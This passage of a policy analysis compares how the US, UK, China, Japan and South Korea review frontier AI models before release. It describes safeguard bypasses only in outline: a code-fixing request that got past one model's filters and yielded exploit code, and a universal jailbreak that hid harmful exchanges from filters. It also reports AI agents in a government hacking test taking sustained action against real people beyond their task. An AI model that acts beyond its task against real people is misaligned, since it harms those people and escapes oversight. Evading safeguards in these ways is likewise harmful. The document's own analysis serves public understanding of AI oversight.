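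Critics most often quote the third clause, which provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. It does not rule out blocking a release, because the order's general provisions preserve every power that agencies already have under other laws. Those provisions also state that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue if the review overran.

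The order therefore sets a threshold for reviewing a model but none for releasing it. It has no provision for what to do if government testers find something alarming on day 29.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check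 users' nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide.

The letter did not detail the danger. David Sacks, previously the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side in public, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

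Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the partner as Amazon, whose researchers had used the technique to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

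Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published a competing test.

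Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

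In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government intervened earlier with the next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

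OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it was starting with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

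OpenAI could in principle have refused this request more easily than an order, but it came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026).

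The government completed its framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Several technology companies came to Washington that day to review it. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework's text, list of participants and legal basis. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no outside oversight.

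In its reply of October 30, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, but its index describes them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the framework is seven pages long. Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, told AI companies which partners the government had cleared to use a model before release. These records date from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to September 17, so officials were approving lists of customers for almost three months. The government cited a draft executive order as the record of its legal authority.

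The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security. That may be true of the hacking benchmarks, and the customer lists contain business secrets, but the argument is less convincing for the whole framework. The Next Web reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials could presumably publish the deadlines, the decision-makers and the procedure for objecting without helping hackers.

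### Threshold, evidence and appeal

The order, the directive and the request worked differently, but none had a public standard for deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with criminal penalties | Voluntary |
| Who decides | The NSA director, on which models qualify for review | The commerce secretary | Two White House offices |
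| Threshold | Classified for review, none for release | None published | None published |
| Public evidence | None required | Officials' and Anthropic's conflicting accounts | None beyond "security concerns" |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | No hearing or appeal in the letters | None, though OpenAI could have refused |

The June directive was hard to interpret because it gave no threshold for a recall. If any way around a model's safeguards justified one, the government was demanding perfect safeguards, which is the strong form of precaution. No current model could meet that standard. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it argued that such a rule would halt new releases across the industry. If a bypass justified a recall only when it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, the rule was much more reasonable, but Fable 5 passed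 it on Anthropic's evidence.

Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does such evaluations. But Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the company's original safeguards and its new ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards that the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate. The department may have had other evidence, but it has not described any.

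Other departments did not check the decision either. An ordinary export license application goes to the departments of State, Defense and Energy for review. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter, the kind Lutnick sent, does not require their agreement. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department has regularly used such letters to stop chip sales to China. The letters work quickly because the government can privately impose a license requirement on one company without a public rulemaking.

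The legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, but someone who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, particularly over the weights, but doubts that it extends to ordinary use over the internet. A legal technology company sued on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

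Export law is also poorly suited to this danger. An American criminal could exploit a bypass as easily as a foreign one, but the directive covered only foreigners. It protected against Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If the company had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving American hackers while barring its own foreign engineers, who might have helped fix the problem.

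The government has not explained what made the models safe to restore on June 30, beyond a filter against one technique and some general promises, or why it cleared GPT-5.6 on July 8 rather than earlier or later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the UK, whose testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before release.

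### Is this licensing?

The charge of "de facto licensing" comes from both left and right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary preapproval, and said on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the prediction had been correct. The free-market R Street Institute called the Fable directive the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees. At the July hearing, Democrats objected to making policy by private letter, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the export bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

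The charge of licensing seems right for GPT-5.6. Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it can sell a product. OpenAI had finished the model and wanted to sell it to everyone, but waited until the government agreed. The main difference from drug approval is that a drug company knows what evidence it must submit and can contest a refusal. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June directive "the worst version" of licensing for this reason.

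The lack of rules also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's campaign early access to a new model and denies it to the other. Anthropic had reason to suspect punishment, because the administration had been fighting the company for months over its refusal to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. In August a judge ruled that earlier actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

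None of this proves that spite caused the June directive. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about the technology as well as about Anthropic. According to Sacks, both developers first received a request, and Anthropic got an order because it refused. A published threshold would have let the public judge whether the government applied the same standard to both.

The framework also leaves out open models, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports. This is odd because precaution is more valuable for open models, whose release nobody can undo, yet only closed models go through review.

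### The case for acting fast

A defender of the June directive can start from Anthropic's own claims. The company considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It was offering the same underlying model, behind filters, to a customer base it estimated at hundreds of millions of people. On the afternoon of June 12, nobody could rule out that a technique that got past the filters in a few cases would work more widely. Waiting for a full investigation would have given any attacker who knew the technique more time to use it.

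Kaivanto's decision model supports a brief suspension in such a case, because a mistaken block does little harm if it is short. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shutdown costs society $20 million a day and a serious bypass would cause $50 billion in damage. A two-day pause to investigate costs $40 million, so it is worthwhile if it prevents the damage and the chance of a serious bypass is above 1 in 1,250. Another 16 days cost $320 million, so extending the pause is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 1 in 156. But the chance should have fallen sharply once tests showed that much weaker models could do the same things.

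So the first weekend of the shutdown is much easier to defend than the following two weeks. Even the first weekend is debatable, because the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and could have raised its concerns then. Still, the speed was valuable. The US government acted three days after the release, whereas the European Commission might need months before it could order extra safeguards in such a case. A better system would keep that speed but make each further week of suspension depend on evidence that the company could challenge.

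The Center for American Progress comes close to this position. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it objects to giving any president sole control.

### What could replace it

Anthropic wants Congress to create a power like the one the government used against it, but with rules on its use. Days before the directive, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

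Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

This plan covers the stage at which the summer's intrusions began, when models were still inside the companies. It would also add the systematic compliance checks that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from California's SB 53. The waiting period would slow development the most. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and could not use the wait productively, each generation would take eight or nine months, and progress would slow by 25% to 33%. The real slowdown would be smaller, since staff could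 keep working with the previous model.

The Center for American Progress proposes giving the government a temporary power to restrict models, including open ones. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. The proposal is less ambitious than Amodei's plan, but it would fix the worst procedural faults of the June directive. It does not specify a threshold either. The article in Just Security argues that the June order's hacking benchmark is a solid basis for a threshold and that review should become mandatory.

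Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. It would score how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on ease of use, because it apparently required little more than a polite request to fix some code. The scale would give officials and companies a common vocabulary, but somebody other than the companies should decide which score triggers a recall.

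The Center for American Progress describes two bills before Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with these problems. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January and would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. It could repair the legal weakness of the June directive, but it would not give companies a threshold, a hearing or an appeal, so by itself it might make arbitrary shutdowns easier.

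Some opponents of licensing distrust the government's move toward approving releases. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* condemned the directive as arbitrary and warned that companies would delay new models for fear of another directive. It also predicted that Anthropic would use the episode to promote the licensing it already wanted. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

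Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its regulation to serve its own interests, often by imposing costs that keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable because a company with billions in revenue can easily house a team of government evaluators, while a challenger about to build its first frontier model might struggle to. Established companies also know the regulators and can supply the experts who write the tests.

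Amodei's defenders can reply that the plan applies to frontier labs, so most startups would face no new duties, and that the power to block training would first affect Anthropic and its largest rivals. Congress could reduce the advantage these labs would still have by paying for the evaluators and publishing the standards. The present arrangement is at least as vulnerable to regulatory capture, since three of the largest developers commented on the draft of a framework that the public and future competitors outside the process still cannot read.

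## The United Kingdom: existing regulators, sandboxes and government testing

The UK has no law specifically for frontier models, and its government has no general power to stop their release. It relies on existing regulators, supervised trials of new products, and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models when developers allow it.

### Five principles and no general law

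The government described this approach as "pro-innovation" in a white paper of March 2023. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, which means that people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

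The principles are guidance, so a regulator can punish a company only for breaking an actual law. If a company sells the medicine chatbot as a tool for choosing treatments, the chatbot probably counts as a medical device, and the medicines regulator can demand evidence and take it off the market. The data protection regulator can act if the chatbot mishandles health records. But no regulator is responsible for the general-purpose model the chatbot runs on, which might also help someone break into a hospital's network.

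In May 2024 the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still thought the sector-by-sector approach was right (*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*). The approach has an advantage for ordinary products, because a medicines regulator, for example, already knows which doses are dangerous. The EU, by contrast, is struggling to write standards that suit hospitals, schools and police forces alike.

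### The promised frontier bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it had not passed them by December 2026.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from being banned from doing so.

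Narayan also overlooks where the models are trained. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in Britain but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. British copyright law therefore does little to restrict a model that a company trains in California and sells in London.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a stronger case against legislation on December 6. He rejected mandatory independent testing because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and Britain might lose access to their models if it passed a law (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). He was speaking after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6 (Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026)). The government wants to use its 2027 G20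 presidency to agree common standards before it introduces a dedicated law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Ministers have not ruled out new rules. In September a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On October 19 the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

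Accounts of this amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith's (2026) critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier. Both accounts may be accurate, because ministers will set the details later in secondary legislation, after consulting industry. On Smith's reading, Reynolds was arguing against a British testing law seven weeks after his own government proposed the power to require tests.

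The government has also reorganized the staff who would write and enforce any new rules. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department, and ministers admitted in September that parts of it had still not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

### Inside the AI Airlock

A regulatory sandbox is a bounded trial of the kind that Kaivanto recommends for uncertain cases. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched one for medical AI, the AI Airlock, in 2024. Applicants had to offer a new product that could benefit patients and that raised a regulatory problem ready for testing. In December 2024 the agency announced the first five products:

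- a Philips tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports
- SmartGuideline, a language model that answers clinicians' questions from national treatment guidelines
- Lenus Stratify, which predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to become seriously ill
- OncoFlow, which helps doctors plan cancer care
- FAMOS, which checks whether other AI tools get worse after a hospital installs them

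In the Airlock, the companies and the agency worked out what evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Participants still had to comply with medical device law, and taking part did not count as approval.

This is hard for a product like SmartGuideline, because a language model may give different answers to the same question or state an invented dose as fact. Suppose testers ask it 500 questions and find no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would mean 600 dangerous answers a year if doctors ask 100,000 questions. To show that there would be no more than 10 a year, the testers would need about 30,000 answers without a dangerous error.

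A small trial can show how a product fails but not that serious failures are rare, so the regulator also needs the product to be monitored after it goes on sale. This is why a tool like FAMOS belonged in the pilot.

The Airlock seems to have influenced the regulator's plans more than the law. The MHRA ran a second round with seven products and set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. In November 2026 the MHRA announced another sandbox, for digital mental health products, in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026).

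In October 2025 the government proposed going further with an AI Growth Lab, which could suspend or change particular regulations for the length of a trial. The Airlock can show that a rule fits AI badly, while a Growth Lab could test what happens without the rule. But patients or customers would bear the risk if the rule turned out to be useful.

### What the financial sandboxes measured

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened its first sandbox in 2016, so there is more evidence about its effects. According to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the regulator accepted 50 of the 146 applications it received in the first two rounds. About 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first round continued towards a wider launch.

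*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, Bank for International Settlements, 2020) compared firms that entered the sandbox with firms that did not. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital than the others, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

These figures may exaggerate the benefit, because firms choose whether to apply and the regulator chooses which applicants to accept. Suppose a strong firm has a 60% chance of raising money and a weak firm has a 20% chance, with or without the sandbox. Suppose also that the regulator is fairly good at spotting strong firms.

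| | Strong firms | Weak firms | Firms that raise money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 10 | 26 | 52% |
| Turned away | 24 | 72 | 29 | 30% |

In this invented example, the accepted firms are 73% more likely to raise money even though the sandbox did nothing for them. Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each firm's funding before and after entry. That removes differences between firms that stay constant over time, but a firm may apply just as its business starts to grow quickly, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

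Even if the whole effect is real, more investment doesn't mean customers were safer. To find out whether a medical sandbox reduces harm, researchers would need a randomized comparison, as they would for the NIST framework.

### Testing by agreement

Sandboxes suit particular products, while Britain's AI Security Institute covers the general-purpose models those products are built on. The government set up the institute in 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

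Under voluntary agreements, developers give the institute access to a model before release. The institute's researchers test the model's abilities, such as hacking, and try to get around its safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. The institute cannot require access, order changes or block a release.

The institute's testing has nevertheless led companies to change some safeguards. In a September 2025 account of its work with the institute and its American counterpart, Anthropic reported that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer many kinds of dangerous request. The method disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters did not recognize them. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of only blocking that method. The same month, OpenAI said that the institute had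 sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes.

Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, and both concern repairs the companies were willing to make. They don't show what would happen if the institute thought a model was too dangerous to release and its developer disagreed.

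The AI Security Institute can test models without permission if their weights are public. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. These findings are useful to defenders everywhere because they suggest how long a head start like Project Glasswing can last. But test results for open models often come too late to affect their release.

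Government testing carries its own risks. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its work. The institute had made much the same mistake as the companies it tests, and Britain went without some of its best evidence for several weeks.

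### Access in September

The institute's dependence on developers' goodwill has long been a problem. In 2024 MPs found that it had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the AI safety summit of November 2023 (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). The MPs wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused.

In September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the institute until the US government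 had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

The White House reversed this request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On October 12 the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the US government. The announcement came almost three weeks after the public began using the September models.

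A missed test matters more when the developer chose to skip it. Suppose ten models reach Britain in a year and one has a serious flaw. If the institute tests nine at random, it has a 90% chance of testing the flawed one, but if that model's developer declines, the chance is zero. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a flaw in September, but the British public had no way to check.

### Is this enough?

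Defenders of the British model can argue that it provides much of the useful information at little cost. Companies know their models well, and a few skilled outsiders with early access can find weaknesses the companies missed. A government laboratory that cooperates with companies may also learn more than an inspector would, since employees who fear a fine have a reason to be careful about what they reveal.

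*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's work but identifies ten gaps around it. Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable. The government has no statutory right of access to models, companies need not report incidents, and ministers have no power to stop a deployment. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan advised developers that cannot control the risks "do not release the system", but no law requires them to follow this advice.

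The committee seems right about the gaps, but Reynolds's worry about access applies to some remedies much more than others. If British law had required testing before release in September, Anthropic and OpenAI might have had to defy the White House or keep their models out of Britain. A duty to give the institute access by the day a model goes on sale in Britain would largely avoid that conflict. Mandatory incident reports would burden developers even less, since the same companies already have to send similar reports to the EU. Neither measure seems likely to make a developer abandon the British market.

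A power to stop releases is harder for Britain to use well. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Such a power could help if an AI agent were malfunctioning inside a British hospital or power company. But if ministers banned a model that was good at hacking, criminals abroad could still use it against British targets, while British companies could no longer use it for defense. The government's preference for an international agreement makes sense for that danger, though the government could pass the reporting and access rules without waiting for one.

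## China, Japan and South Korea: three laws compared

China, Japan and South Korea all promote AI as national policy, but they check it at different points. A Chinese company must complete a safety assessment before launching a public chatbot. Japan's law has no penalties, and the government gives advice after something goes wrong. South Korea's law imposes binding duties, but the government has mostly suspended fines until at least January 2027.

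### What a Chinese chatbot must pass

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, regulates chatbots under interim measures that took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public that have "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In practice, this includes almost any chatbot open to the public, but not tools that companies use only internally.

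Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the provider has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. The service filing is based on a safety assessment. China's national cybersecurity standards committee described the tests for this assessment in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.

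The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. Its main tests have numerical pass marks.

| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
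| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last two tests limit both mistakes in Kaivanto's decision model, but in single answers rather than whole products. A provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about history or religion.

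The pass marks are much too loose for rare but serious harm. The medicine chatbot, which gave dangerous answers to 0.2% of questions, would easily have met the 90% mark without its filter. A chatbot that gave a working recipe for a nerve agent once in 1,000 answers could meet it too.

Newer rules for companion chatbots require providers to assess safety and report to the provincial office before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). User thresholds are a sensible trigger for harms that depend on the number of people exposed. If a companion chatbot harms one user in 10,000 each month, a service with 1,000 users will probably harm nobody in its first month, while one with 100,000 will harm about ten people.

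### Has prior approval slowed deployment?

The number of approved services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). The CAC added 446 in 2025, for a total of 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It added 48 more in January and February 2026 and, as Digital Policy Alert reports, another 72 in March and April.

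Small companies also have an easier route. An application that calls a model someone else has already filed only has to be registered with the local regulator. By the end of 2025, regulators had registered 435 such applications.

These figures show that approval has not prevented a large market from developing, but they don't show how long each company waited. If 40 services applied every month and each waited five months, officials would still approve 40 a month from the sixth month on, as many as if nobody had waited. The register also leaves out products that failed and products that companies never submitted.

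Baidu, the Chinese search company, demonstrated its chatbot Ernie on March 16, 2023, but opened it to the general public only on August 31, after receiving approval. Baidu may have needed some of those five and a half months to improve the product anyway, and officials were still writing the rules. Prior approval appears to have delayed the first chatbots and probably still adds some time to each launch, but nobody seems to have published data on how much.

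### Content control and catastrophic risk

The launch assessment mostly controls content. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these risks. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos could therefore pass if its answers about politics were acceptable.

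The interim measures also regulate services rather than models. Publishing a model's weights is not clearly a service to the Chinese public, so a developer might do it without filing. China's strictest check therefore applies to hosted chatbots, which are easier to withdraw than published weights. Chinese developers built the two open models that Britain's AI Security Institute found to be only months behind the best closed models at hacking.

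China's guidance on the larger dangers is voluntary. The standards committee published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025, a year after the first version. The new version gives more attention to loss of human control and to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It suggests grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. It does not set a capability level at which a developer must stop.

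The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western frontier safety framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by a research institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model below both lines can go ahead with routine precautions, one between them needs stronger safeguards and restricted deployment, and development or deployment should stop for one above the red line.

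The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models against these lines. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The testers also could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The framework does not bind the companies that build China's leading commercial models. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 companies that signed general safety commitments in December 2024, but none of the twelve companies with a published frontier safety framework at the end of 2025 was Chinese. China currently takes a precautionary approach to what chatbots say and a largely innovation-led approach to dangerous capabilities.

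### Japan: advice without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in June 2025. Its text (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025) is mostly about research, computing facilities, education and government use of AI. The Act created a headquarters made up of the entire cabinet and led by the prime minister.

Under Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act, companies that develop or use AI should "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries with it, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. Only the duty to cooperate is firm, and the law has no penalty for breaking it.

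Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines. Version 1.2 of its guidelines for businesses came out on March 31, 2026 and covers AI agents for the first time, according to the consultancy TIMEWELL. The guidelines are voluntary, but a court might reasonably question a company's decision to ignore them. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) suggests that following them could help if people later question whether the directors did their duty.

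If the medicine chatbot poisoned several patients in Japan, the government could act under Article 16. Officials would analyze how the harm happened, consider countermeasures, and give the company guidance and advice. They could also publish information about the case, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The headquarters could ask the company for help if "particularly necessary", but the act gives the government no power to force the company to hand over its test results, pay a fine or withdraw the chatbot. To do that, officials would have to use other laws, such as those on medical devices or personal data.

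Publicity can be a strong sanction against a company that sells to Japanese hospitals, but it is much weaker against an anonymous app developer or a foreign one with few Japanese customers. It also works only after someone has noticed the harm, because the act does not require companies to report incidents.

Japan's approach resembles Winter and Bullock's radical optionality, which favors preparing now and restricting later. Morrison Foerster explains that Japan's AI Safety Institute, established in February 2024, develops ways to test AI. TIMEWELL reports that the first national AI plan, from December 2025, aims to expand the institute to about 200 staff. The act also requires the government to review it as technology and international policy change. But Japan has left out mandatory reports to government, which Winter and Bullock considered among the cheapest and most useful preparations.

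### South Korea: high-impact systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Its two main sets of duties cover "high-impact" uses and the most powerful models. A single system can fall under both, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. Providers of generative AI must also tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output.

A system is high-impact if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The areas listed in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, police use of biometric data, school assessment, hiring and loans.

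The company must decide whether a product is high-impact before offering it. The lawyer 이근우 (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, explains how this works for recruitment, where the line is close to the EU's. Software that corrects typing errors in applications only assists the recruiter, but software that ranks the candidates effectively decides who fails, even if an employee copies the ranking and signs it. A company that concludes its product is not high-impact should still record its reasons so that it can prove it checked.

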